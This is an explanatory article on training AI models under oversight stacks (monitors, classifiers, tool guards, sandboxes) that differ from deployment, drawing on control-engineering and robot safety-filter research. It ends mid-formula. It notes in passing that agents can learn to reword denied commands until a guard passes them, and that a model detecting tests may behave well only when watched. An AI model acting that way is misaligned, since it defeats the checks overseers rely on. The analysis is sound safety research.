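# Training AI models with and without the oversight they are deployed under

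## What an oversight stack is and how training and deployment can differ

An oversight stack is the set of components outside an AI model that watch, score, block or change what the model does. A company running a coding agent might have a second model read the agent's actions, a filter refuse certain requests, an approval step before risky commands, and an engineer review the logs afterwards. Developers can switch each of these on or off separately during training, while they are still adjusting the model's behaviour, and during deployment, when people use the finished model.

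The oversight stack a model is trained under often differs from the one it is deployed under. Developers may add a safeguard after training ends, or train the model under a restriction that they later remove. This can matter because a model learns which actions are worthwhile from their results, and the stack present during training helps determine those results. Control engineers face a related problem when they model a factory process, because a controller left running at the time can bias their estimates.

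### The usual components

A monitor reads a model's actions or reasoning and flags problems, but doesn't necessarily block anything. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement for AI agents, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and chain of thought (the text in which it plans those actions). AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch problems in a particular system.

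Large developers run monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with activation probes, which inspect the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. The layers are mostly a way to limit cost. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the first detectors run on every token (roughly, every word fragment) the model produces, and more expensive investigators examine what those detectors escalate.

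A classifier labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not, and can stop a response. *LiSA* (2026), a method for improving classifiers after release, treats the classifier as a function that maps an input to 0 for "allow" or 1 for "refuse". The base function stays fixed, but it is supplemented by a growing memory of user-reported corrections. Even a model trained with the launch-day classifier switched on would therefore be running behind a somewhat different one some months later.

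A tool guard approves or denies an agent's tool call before it runs. It may be as simple as a list of permitted commands. Its counterpart in robotics and reinforcement learning is the safety filter, known as a shield in much of the research literature, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. With either device, it helps to distinguish the proposed action, which is the model's output, from the executed action, which the system carries out.

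A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the model's code can reach, so a bad action can do less damage. This protection doesn't depend on evaluating the model's actions.

People are also part of the oversight stack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "human in the loop" covers many different jobs: a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, step in during execution, inspect the finished work or investigate an incident. A person who has to review every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeping human review for high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain ones.

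### Reinforcement learning, policy and reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the learner observes its situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The learner chooses actions according to a policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from situations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the learner can expect, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones.

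A language model's action might be a passage of text or a tool call, and the reward might come from a test suite or from another model's score. Either way, a low reward carries no information about why it was low. If a guard stops a command and the reward for a stopped command is zero, the learning algorithm treats the command as worth zero, without accounting for the damage it would have done.

### Four ways to be present in training

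"We trained with the guard on" can mean several things, and a single guard can do more than one of them.

**It can change which action the system executes.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) is the standard reference. It builds shields from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. In one example, a hot water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close.

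Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield in either of two places. It can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can sit after the learner and replace any unsafe choice. A drawback of the first design is that the learner never proposes an unsafe action, so it gets no practice at declining one. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) expresses the same idea as an operation on probabilities. The shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others so they sum to one, with a default policy for situations where no action is safe. This works well if the shield is accurate, but an inaccurate shield can also rule out the best safe action.

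**It can change the reward.** When a shield swaps one action for another, developers have to decide what reward to assign to the action the learner proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, compared several ways of recording an overridden action and found that subtracting a penalty for each override worked best. A component can also change the reward without blocking anything, for example if developers subtract a monitor's suspicion score from the reward. Letting a component's score affect the reward is called grading.

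**It can add a message that the model reads.** A tool guard that denies a command often returns a denial message, which the agent reads before writing its next step. In training, the agent can learn to respond to denials by asking the user, looking for a permitted route, or rewording the command until it gets through. The shield placed after the learner needs no such message, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that their learner works without any indication that the shield is there.

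A message to a model can change its behaviour even when nothing is blocked. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, Korbak and colleagues asked 13 reasoning models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The frontier models mostly failed, with success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%. Telling models that they were being monitored or evaluated raised the rates slightly but noticeably. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it shows that models respond to such information but not what they would learn from it over a long training run.

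**Oversight during training can merely record, with the power to halt the run.** OpenAI's training monitors are the clearest case. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A separate system then halts model output within 35 seconds of the decision, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Until someone stops the run, the executed actions and the rewards are the same as they would be without a monitor.

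Using a monitor only for recording takes some discipline, because its alerts are an obvious thing to train on. OpenAI has committed not to put optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of its frontier models, which rules out the most direct route from monitor to reward. Halting training may also affect the model, because it learns from different data if engineers discard the episodes that set off alarms, or repair the environment and restart. This is an inference about how training works, not a measured effect.

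### Four combinations, two of them mismatches

Each component of an oversight stack can be present or absent in training, and present or absent in deployment. If it is present in both phases or absent from both, the model runs under the conditions it learned in. A mismatch occurs when the component is absent in training and added later for deployment, or present in training and later removed for deployment.

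Adding a guard after training is convenient. A shield that corrects actions after the learner has chosen them works even on a policy that has stopped learning, which Alshiekh and colleagues count as a big advantage of the design. Leaving the guard out of training also saves money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). Before August 2026, the company concentrated its monitors on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover every training run that involved tools. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as one called Sol.

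Sandboxes, by contrast, tend to be more restrictive in training than in deployment. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and to company systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives a good reason for this difference, which is that a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

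Human approval can also be removed deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that they earn their autonomy. If an agent was also trained with those approvals in place, relaxing them leaves it with less oversight than it had in training, and the evidence of its reliability comes from when the approvals were still required.

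One company can thus have both mismatches in different parts of its stack, so there is no single answer to whether training matches deployment. Oversight in the two phases can also partly match, as when a developer uses a classifier to set rewards in training and to block responses in deployment, or runs the same tool guard with a stricter threshold in one phase than in the other.

### A shortcut with and without a guard

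A small example with invented numbers shows why the direction of the mismatch matters. It assumes an idealised learner that maximises average reward and has tried every action often enough to estimate each one's average reward accurately.

Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. The safe route always earns a reward of 6. The shortcut earns 10 in 80% of cases, but in the other 20% it does damage and earns −40. The shortcut's average reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so a learner with no guard takes the safe route.

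Now suppose there is a guard in front of the shortcut during training. The guard stops every attempt that would have done damage and lets the harmless ones through. A stopped attempt earns 0, so the shortcut is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. That is more than the other route's 6, so the guarded learner takes the shortcut, which is the correct choice while the guard is there.

What happens in deployment depends on whether the guard is still there.

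| Guard in training | Guard in deployment | Route learned | Average reward in deployment | Attempts that do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe | 6 | 0% |
| No | Yes (added later) | Safe | 6 | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | Shortcut | 8 | 0% |
| Yes | No (removed later) | Shortcut | 0 | 20% |

If the guard is added after training, the agent keeps to the safe route and misses the 2 extra points it could now get from the shortcut. Removing the guard after training is worse, because the average drops from 8 to 0 and one attempt in five does damage. If the developer can't be sure that the guard will stay, training with it gives a higher average only if the guard is there more than 75% of the time. Below that, the shortcut averages less than the safe route's 6 points.

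Alshiekh and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. They write that if the learner credits a blocked action with the reward of the safe action that replaced it, unsafe choices can become part of its best policy, and the shield has to stay on after training. Crediting rewards this way would make the shortcut more valuable in this example. If the guard sent the agent down the safe route whenever it stopped a harmful attempt, a blocked attempt would earn 6 instead of 0, and the shortcut would be worth 9.2.

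A penalty can undo this. If the learner loses *p* points for every block, the shortcut is worth 8 − 0.2*p*, which falls below 6 once *p* is greater than 10. The learner then returns to the safe route and earns 6 whether or not the guard is kept in deployment. Unguarded training produced the same policy, but here the learner reaches it without doing damage along the way, which may be the main reason to have a guard in a factory or on a live server. If the guard stays, this policy again earns 2 points less than the shortcut would without the penalty. But Alshiekh and colleagues see no guarantee that a punished action disappears from the final policy, and they want the shield left on even when penalties are used.

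Real guards also miss some harmful attempts. If this one misses 10% of them, and harmful attempts are 20% of the total, damage occurs in 2% of all attempts and lowers the shortcut's average score by 0.8 points, to 7.2. The learner still takes the shortcut. So an agent trained and deployed with this guard does damage in 2% of its attempts, while an agent that never had a guard does none, because it avoids the shortcut. The guard would have to miss more than a quarter of the harmful attempts before the learner avoided the shortcut too.

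How much a guard misses therefore matters. For human reviewers, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes measuring this by slipping known-bad outputs into the approval queue and counting how many get through. A guard that blocks too much has the opposite effect on the learner from one that misses too much. If it blocked every shortcut, harmful or not, the shortcut would be worth 0 and the learner would stay on the safe route.

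One important assumption is that the training reward includes the −40 for damage. If nobody scores the damage, a harmful attempt earns 0. An unguarded learner then also values the shortcut at 8 and takes it, so training without the guard teaches it nothing about harm.

The other is that the learner finds the best policy and sticks to it. Practical algorithms don't always do this, and some ignore overrides altogether, which changes the result again. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to learn to cross a small grid world without slipping into lava. The agent trained without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

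## A factory process modelled while its controller is running

The guarded learner in the last example only had data on the shortcut with a guard in front of it, so it could only estimate the value of the shortcut and guard together. Control engineers have worked on a version of this problem for about half a century and have exact results on when it can be solved.

A factory process such as a furnace has an input (the fuel valve setting) and an output (the temperature). A controller reads the temperature and adjusts the valve. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output affects the next input. When the controller is disconnected, the loop is open. An engineer who wants to improve the controller usually needs a mathematical model of the furnace alone. Estimating that model from records made while the controller was running is called closed-loop identification.

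### Why the controller stays on

The obvious experiment is to switch the controller off, move the valve and record the temperature, but this is often not allowed. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives security and production as common reasons for leaving controllers on. In economies and living organisms, it adds, the feedback may be part of the system, so there is no separate controller to switch off. Enqvist's Linköping University lecture *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* notes that a special open-loop experiment may also be too expensive, whereas a factory already has records from normal operation.

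Some processes are also unstable without control. In one of their own experiments, Gustavsson and colleagues let a metal ball roll freely along a bar that a motor could tilt. Without a controller, the ball quickly rolls off the end. They therefore left a simple controller running, shifted its target so that the ball travelled from one end of the bar to the other, and recorded 20 seconds of data. By basic physics, the bar's tilt should determine the ball's acceleration. Their model matched this over a wide range of frequencies, though not for very slow movements.

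### What feedback does to a simple estimate

Suppose the process is as simple as possible:

*y* = *bu* + *e*

Here *u* is the input, *y* is the output, and *b* is the number the engineer wants to know. The term *e* is noise, which covers everything else that moves the output. The controller sets the input by the rule

*u* = *r* − *ky*

where *k* is how strongly it pushes back against the output, and *r* is a signal that the engineer adds from outside the loop. Engineers call this added variation excitation. Assume that *r* and *e* both average zero and are independent of each other.

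The standard way to estimate *b* is least squares, which fits a line to *y* against *u* and takes its slope. The slope equals the covariance of *u* and *y* divided by the variance of *u*. When the controller is off, *u* is just *r*, which is independent of the noise, so the slope gives *b*. When the controller is on, positive noise raises *y*, and the controller responds by lowering *u*. Low inputs therefore coincide with high noise, and the slope combines the input's effect on the output with the controller's reaction to the noise.

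Substituting each equation into the other shows how large the damage is:

*y* = (*br* + *e*) / (1 + *bk*)

*u* = (*r* − *ke*) / (1 + *bk*)

The trouble comes from the −*ke* in the second line, which puts the noise into the input. Because *r* and *e* are independent, the covariance of *u* and *y* is (*b* var(*r*) − *k* var(*e*)) / (1 + *bk*)², and the variance of *u* is (var(*r*) + *k*² var(*e*)) / (1 + *bk*)². Dividing one by the other, least squares settles on

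(*b* var(*r*) − *k* var(*e*)) / (var(*r*) + *k*² var(*e*))

When *b* = 2, *k* = 1 and var(*e*) = 1, the correct answer is 2, but the estimate depends on how much excitation the engineer adds.

| var(*r*) | Share of input variance due to excitation | Estimate of *b* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 99 | 99% | 1.97 | −0.03 |

With no excitation (*r* = 0), the controller enforces *u* = −*ky* at every moment, so every recorded point lies on the line *y* = −*u*/*k*. The estimate of *b* is therefore −1/*k*, which has the wrong sign and depends only on the controller, not on the true value of *b*. The engineer might still believe it describes the furnace.

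In the other rows, the estimate is an average of *b* and −1/*k*, weighted by the shares of the input's variance that come from the excitation and the noise, respectively. At 50% the estimate is halfway between 2 and −1, which is 0.5. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove its bias.

Practical methods fail in the same way. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that correlation analysis and spectral analysis (which estimates a process's response one frequency at a time) return the inverse of the feedback if nothing excites the loop. Enqvist's lecture gives the limit of the spectral estimate, which is the counterpart of the formula above at each frequency.

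The example leaves out the delay that a real loop has somewhere. Its input affects the output at the same instant as the controller reads the output. If the noise at each sample is independent of earlier noise, a delay removes the bias, because the controller can only have reacted to old noise. But many disturbances last. If this minute's disturbance resembles last minute's, an input that reacted to the old one is correlated with the new one, and the bias returns.

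### Three methods of recovering the process

Engineers group the remedies into three families: direct, indirect and joint input-output methods.

**The direct method** uses only the recorded inputs and outputs, as if the loop had been open. It works because its model describes both the process and how the noise carries over from one moment to the next. If the noise is described well, the model can predict the lasting part of a disturbance and subtract it. The remaining noise is new, so the controller can't yet have reacted to it.

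Enqvist gives a formula for what happens when the noise model is wrong. At each frequency, the squared bias is the product of three quantities:

(variance of the fresh noise / power of the input) × (share of input power that feedback from the noise contributes) × (error in the noise model)²

If any of them is close to zero, so is the bias. In an open loop the feedback share is exactly zero, so a crude noise model can bias the estimate of the process only when the loop is closed. Enqvist demonstrates this with 10,000 samples from a simple process under a standard industrial controller. A model with the right structure for the process but a simplified noise model gave a biased estimate, and using the correct noise structure made the estimate accurate. An engineer who doesn't know the right structure can fit a very large model (Enqvist's had 150 coefficients) and simplify it afterwards.

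The direct method needs no knowledge of the controller, however complicated it is, and gives the best possible accuracy if the chosen family of models includes both the true process and the true noise.

In **the indirect method**, the engineer first estimates the effect of the excitation *r* on the output of the whole loop. This is safe even with a crude noise model, because *r* is independent of the noise. In the example, the effect is *b* / (1 + *bk*), or 2/3. The engineer then uses the known value of *k* to recover *b*, dividing 2/3 by 1 − (2/3 × 1) to get 2.

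However, the calculation is accurate only if the engineer knows the controller exactly. If the controller's real setting is 1 but the documentation gives 0.9, the same calculation returns about 1.67. Enqvist warns that even a valve reaching the end of its range counts as this kind of error, because the controller then no longer follows its formula.

**The joint input-output method** treats the input and the output as two results of the same excitation. In the example, one unit of *r* raises *y* by 2/3 and *u* by 1/3, a ratio of 2. The engineer can calculate this ratio without knowing *k*. In statistics, *r* is called an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the input. This method and the indirect one typically give noisier estimates than a direct method with a good noise model.

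### Records that fit more than one process

A better method can't rescue every set of records. Consider a process with some memory:

*y*(*t*) = 0.9 *y*(*t* − 1) + 0.5 *u*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

If the controller applies *u* = −*y* and there is no excitation, each output is 0.4 times the previous one plus noise. A different process, with a memory of 0.4 and an input that has no effect, would produce exactly the same records. So would endless combinations of memory and input effect in between, and knowing the controller's setting doesn't narrow them down. Gustavsson and colleagues make this point with the same type of process.

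One remedy is excitation, in which the engineer adds an independent signal to every input. According to Gustavsson and colleagues, if these signals vary richly enough, no form of feedback prevents the engineer from modelling the process.

Another is to switch between controllers. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through the case of two. Suppose the controller above runs for part of the time with *u* = −*y* and for the rest with *u* = −0.5*y*. During the second period each output is 0.65 times the previous one. The engineer now has two equations for the memory *m* and the input effect *b*:

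*m* − *b* = 0.4

*m* − 0.5*b* = 0.65

The equations have a single solution, 0.9 and 0.5. Pelckmans shows that this works if and only if the two settings differ. For processes with as many inputs as outputs, Gustavsson and colleagues find that two suitably different controllers are enough. They suggest switching between controllers when an added test signal would disturb production too much, since it may be easier to find several acceptable controllers than one good enough to keep production acceptable with the signal added.

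A single fixed controller is occasionally enough, if it is complicated enough or the process has a long enough delay. But the engineer can be sure of this only by knowing the complexity of the process in advance. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the engineer can't check afterwards from the records, because adding any multiple of the controller's equation to the process's equation gives a different process that fits them equally well. A model can therefore fit its data perfectly and still be wrong, with no sign of the error in the data.

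### Accuracy depends on what the model is for

Even when the records are enough to determine the process, good control makes it harder to measure. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, compared the three methods under low noise and found poor accuracy at the frequencies where the controller performs well. In their approximation for a single experiment, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the fraction of a disturbance that gets past the controller. A controller that lets through a tenth of each disturbance therefore makes the variance 100 times as large as it would be with the same excitation and no feedback.

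Gustavsson and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair. A factory experiment is usually limited by how much the output may vary, and a controller reduces that variation, which leaves room for a stronger test signal. They tested this on a 255,000-ton supertanker in the Indian Ocean, modelling how its heading responds to the rudder. They compared a 78-minute run without automatic steering to a 59-minute run with a controller on and extra rudder movements added. With the controller on, the rudder signal varied about four times as much and the heading only about a quarter as much, yet the two models were similarly accurate. Their rule of thumb is to use feedback to reduce the output's variation as far as possible, then add a test signal until the variation reaches the permitted level.

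In *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) assume that the engineer wants the model only to compute a controller. They therefore score an experiment by how far the output under the computed controller strays from the output under the ideal controller, rather than by how far the model is from the process. The ideal controller is the one an engineer would design with perfect knowledge of the process.

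The process with a memory of 0.9 and an input effect of 0.5 shows why this changes the answer. The controller that keeps its output as steady as possible is *u* = −1.8*y*, which cancels the memory and leaves only the noise. Suppose this ideal controller is already running, with no excitation. The records can't distinguish the true process from one with a memory of 0.45 and an input effect of 0.25, or from any other pair in the same ratio. But an engineer who designs a controller from any of those models arrives at *u* = −1.8*y* again. The experiment fails to identify the process and still gives the right controller. (This is an extreme illustration. The theorem itself requires enough excitation to identify the process.)

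The general result is a comparison of variances. After an open-loop experiment, the error in the computed controller at a given frequency has a variance of approximately

(*n*/*N*) · *h* · (*q* + *p* · σ²/Φ)

where *n* is the complexity of the model, *N* the number of samples, *h* the strength of the noise at that frequency relative to its fresh part, σ² the variance of the fresh part and Φ the power of the test input. The factors *q* and *p* measure how sensitive the design is to errors in the noise model and in the process model. If the best controller for the purpose is running during the experiment, the term with *p* disappears. An open-loop experiment could only match this with an infinitely strong input.

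The theorem comes with a list of conditions:

- The process is linear and doesn't change over time.
- The family of models includes the true process, so the only errors come from noise in a limited record.
- The engineer estimates both the process and the noise, using the direct method.
- At each frequency, the controller is a smooth function of the estimated process and noise at that frequency, and depends on both.

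The last condition rules out some popular design methods. The second is the hardest to meet in practice, because real models are usually simplified. Hjalmarsson and colleagues describe most of the earlier arguments for using closed-loop data with simplified models as heuristic and supported by simulations.

For two common design goals, keeping the output steady and making the loop follow a chosen pattern of response, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal controller, which is what the experiment is meant to find. Hjalmarsson and colleagues call this part of their result "apparently useless".

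The proposed solution is to work in rounds. The engineer first collects some open-loop data and fits a model, then designs a provisional controller, runs it, collects more data and fits the model again. With enough data in total, this provably works better than collecting all the data in open loop. The engineer can also repeat the cycle.

Each simulated experiment used 1,000 samples. At two strengths of test signal, open-loop data led to a loss of performance 14 and 74 times as large as data collected under the ideal controller. Those ratios overstate the advantage of the closed loop, because its input varied about 9 and 54 times as much. With equal input variance, the improvement would still have been more than 50%. The two-stage version did almost as well as the ideal experiment for most ways of dividing the time between the stages. If the open-loop stage was too short, however, the provisional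 controller sometimes made the process unstable, and the reported averages exclude those runs.

Working in rounds can also go wrong because certain combinations of controller and method are guaranteed to produce a model that the present controller would fail to stabilise, as Codrons, Anderson and Gevers (2002) show in *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller*. The engineer knows that such a model is wrong, because the real process is running stably under that controller. The model is also a poor basis for the next design, since the usual safety checks on a new controller start from a model that is stable under the old one. Codrons and colleagues recommend choosing carefully where to inject the excitation, or searching only among models that the present controller stabilises.

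### Neural networks and unstable processes

For linear processes, engineers have long had a formula that covers every model a given controller stabilises. Extending it to nonlinear processes was much harder. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) does so by building a copy of the known controller into the model. The model uses this copy to calculate what the controller would have contributed to the input, then subtracts that contribution. A trainable neural network that is always stable predicts the output from the remainder. Any network of this type gives a model that the controller stabilises, provided the controller is well behaved. The method can also represent any process that the controller stabilises.

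The construction also simplifies training, because the controller and its copy cancel out when the model runs in a loop with the real controller. Only the network's response to the excitation remains, so training becomes an ordinary open-loop problem with the excitation as input. Boroujeni and colleagues show that the method finds the true process if the process is linear and there is enough data.

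In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) tested the method more thoroughly. One test used a simulated process that is unstable without its controller. They trained each type of model 40 times. The original controller failed to stabilise the learned model in 25% of runs with a standard neural network fitted by the direct method, and in none of the runs with the built-in copy.

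More basically, training the direct models diverged without safeguards, and with safeguards it produced stable models of an unstable process. The records were collected while a controller held the process steady, and the models reproduced that steadiness as if it were a property of the process itself.

A second experiment, on a simulated robot moving in a plane, again showed that excitation matters. Meroi and colleagues scored models on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the average. With weak excitation, a direct model passed the test with the controller on but scored −28 with it off. Stronger excitation closed the gap between the methods. When they increased the noise instead, the direct model's open-loop score fell from 82.9 to −7.0, while the indirect model's fell from 86.7 to 60.9.

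The indirect method also leaves some bias in a nonlinear loop, where the noise and the excitation no longer separate cleanly. The bias grows roughly with the square of the noise, so halving the noise cuts it to about a quarter. Meroi and colleagues claim full consistency only for linear processes, and their results come from simulations with a controller they knew exactly.

### From controllers to oversight

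None of these papers discusses AI oversight, so the comparison with AI training below is an inference. It has two versions, because either the developer or the learning algorithm can correspond to the engineer.

| In the factory | A developer studies a model from its logs | An agent learns from guarded results |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Developer | Learning algorithm |
| Process | The model and its tasks | The environment |
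| Controller | Oversight component | Guard |
| Noise | Variation in the tasks and in the model's responses | Chance in the outcomes |
| Excitation | Random changes in the amount of oversight | Switching the guard on and off at random |

A developer can measure the effect of the oversight policy and mistake it for a property of the model. Suppose each unit of scrutiny prevents two incidents, but reviewers scrutinise an agent more closely on days when it causes more incidents. The logs will then show high scrutiny alongside high incident counts. With the same numbers as in the furnace example, a developer analysing those logs would estimate that each unit of scrutiny adds one incident. If the developer adds random variation to the level of scrutiny, with nine times the variance of the noise, the estimate becomes 1.7 incidents prevented per unit, close to the true value of two.

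The danger for the agent is that some outcomes never occur during training. In the shortcut example, a guard that stops every harmful attempt also keeps the −40 out of the data, so the training records would be identical whether the true damage was 4 points or 4,000. Switching the guard off at random in 5% of 1,000 attempts, inside a sandbox where the damage is simulated, would produce about 10 harmful outcomes to learn from. Alternating between two guard thresholds would correspond to switching controllers, but it would help only if at least one threshold let some harmful attempts through.

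The three methods also carry over, at least roughly. With the indirect method, a developer would measure the guarded system as a whole and then work out what the guard contributed. This may be easier with software than with a valve, because the developer can rerun an automated guard on old logs if its exact version still exists, though a human reviewer is much harder to rerun. With the joint method, the developer would compare how the random changes affected both the oversight and the behaviour, without needing to know the reviewer's rule.

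Hjalmarsson and colleagues' result suggests a reason to keep oversight switched on. If an oversight component will remain in deployment and the aim is to improve it, logs collected while it is running may be more useful, and improving it in rounds makes sense. If someone may later remove the component, the developer needs to know what the model does without it. The stable-looking models in Meroi and colleagues' experiment are a reason not to infer this from logs collected with the component running.

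The furnace analogy fails in an important way, because a policy in training is optimised for reward, and training can push it towards rewarded misbehaviour that a monitor misses. A furnace has no such objective. Its disturbances aren't directed at the controller's weak points, and its valve has the same effect whether the controller is on, off or switching.

Excitation can therefore change the behaviour that the developer wants to measure, which does not happen with a furnace, however much test signal is added. In the shortcut example, removing the guard in 5% of attempts leaves the learner on the shortcut, but removing it in more than 25% returns the learner to the safe route. Freezing the model's weights during the experiment avoids the problem, but then the results apply only to that version of the model.

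A model with frozen weights may still notice the oversight. The calculations above all assume that the excitation is independent of the noise. A furnace can't detect which valve movements are tests, but a model may be able to tell from a denial message or its instructions whether a guard is active. Korbak and colleagues' test of telling models about monitoring suggests that such information can matter. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the runs without a guard will look as clean as the runs with one, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the guard is unnecessary.

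## Robots trained with and without their safety filter

The last of these complications doesn't arise with robots. A drone's policy receives positions, speeds and angles, with no instructions or denial messages, so experimenters can switch its safety filter on or off without telling the policy. The proposed and executed actions are also numbers, so experimenters can easily measure how much the filter changed the action.

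### A filter added after training

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig studied the Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. Fifty times a second, their predictive safety filter takes the action the policy proposes and uses a model of the drone to plan 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. If some sequence of later actions would bring the drone to a known safe region without breaking a limit, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action for which such a sequence exists.

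In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 time steps, depending on how close it was to its target position. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so trying to follow the path perfectly would keep triggering the filter.

This can cause chattering, in which the policy keeps proposing a forbidden action, the filter keeps correcting it, and the drone moves in jerks. A policy trained with no filter and no penalties scored 222.1 points on its own, but only 200.2 with the filter added. Part of that loss was unavoidable, since the filter kept the drone away from the outermost parts of the path. The rest came from the policy's lack of practice with the filter, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried to fix with three changes to training:

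- The filter corrects the policy's actions during training too.
- The policy loses points for each correction. The penalty is a chosen weight times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.
- Each episode starts from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan.

With all three changes and a penalty weight of 1, the drone scored 214.1 with the filter on, recovering nearly two thirds of its drop from 222.1. A measure of how abruptly its commands changed also fell from 16.4 to 7.5.

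However, a simpler remedy did almost as well. Another policy was trained without the filter but lost 0.1 points for every step in which it broke a limit. With the filter added after training, it scored 210.3, and its commands were even smoother, at 4.7. The bigger difference was during training, when this policy broke limits in 67% of steps, compared with about 0.2% for the policies trained with the filter.

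Training with the filter also passed 200 points in about 40% as many steps as training with no filter or penalty. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so in simulation it took longer overall to reach that score. On a real drone, where flight time and crashes are expensive, the number of steps matters more.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie drone with the filter on. The policy trained with no filter or penalty scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, and the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1. A policy trained with only a penalty for breaking limits again came close, at 311.7. A real drone matches the filter's model less closely than a simulated one does, so the filter has to be more cautious. This may be why training with the filter helped more than in simulation.

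### Errors that build up when the filter comes late

A filter can also take a policy into situations that were absent from its training. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded behaviour, such as a human driver's.

In one example, the human driver always keeps a constant distance from the car in front, but the imitator occasionally drifts out of position. Without a filter, it would continue into a dangerous state, but it experienced that state in training and learned to recover from it. A filter added after training would only let it pull onto the side strip at that point. The car is safe there, but the imitator never learned to leave the side strip, so it stays there for the rest of the journey.

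As a hypothetical example, suppose the imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting at each step, and an unfiltered drift lasts two steps. Over a journey of 100 steps, the unfiltered imitator spends an average of 0.2 steps out of position, and the filtered one about 5. Over 200 steps, the averages are 0.4 and about 19. Doubling the journey doubles the unfiltered average but nearly quadruples the filtered one, because the filtered car has more chances to get stuck and more time to stay stuck.

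Geiger and Straehle prove general limits on the gap between the imitator's total cost and the human's over *T* steps:

filter in training and deployment: gap ≤ 2*εTC*

filter in deployment only: gap ≤ (4*ε*/*ν*)*T*²*C*

Here *ε* measures how far the trained imitator's mix of states and actions is from the human's, *C* is the largest possible cost of one step, and *ν* is the share of time the human spends in the rarest state they visit. The second limit grows with the square of the journey's length. A better proof couldn't make it linear in general, because Geiger and Straehle also construct a case, like the side strip, in which the gap grows in proportion to *εT*² until most of the journey is lost.

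The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, a human who always acts safely, and a filter that changes only actions the human never takes. They also take *ε* as given. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that a safety filter can make this kind of training less stable. If the filter increases *ε*, some of the advantage disappears.

The difference was much smaller on real data. In a test on about 1,500 recorded highway trajectories, imitators with no filter crashed or left the road in 11% or 13% of runs, depending on the type of policy. The filter reduced this to zero, whether it was used in training or only added later. The average distance from the human's position was 0.57 to 0.60 with the filter in training and 0.59 to 0.60 with the filter added later. But the measurement covered only four seconds of driving, which gives errors little time to build up.

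### A theorem in favour of the same filter throughout

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that an ideal filter costs nothing in the long run if it is present in both training and deployment. They treat the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action *a* in state *s*, the filter *φ* converts it into the executed action *φ*(*s*, *a*). The policy then receives the reward for that action:

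*r*<sub>filtered</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*))

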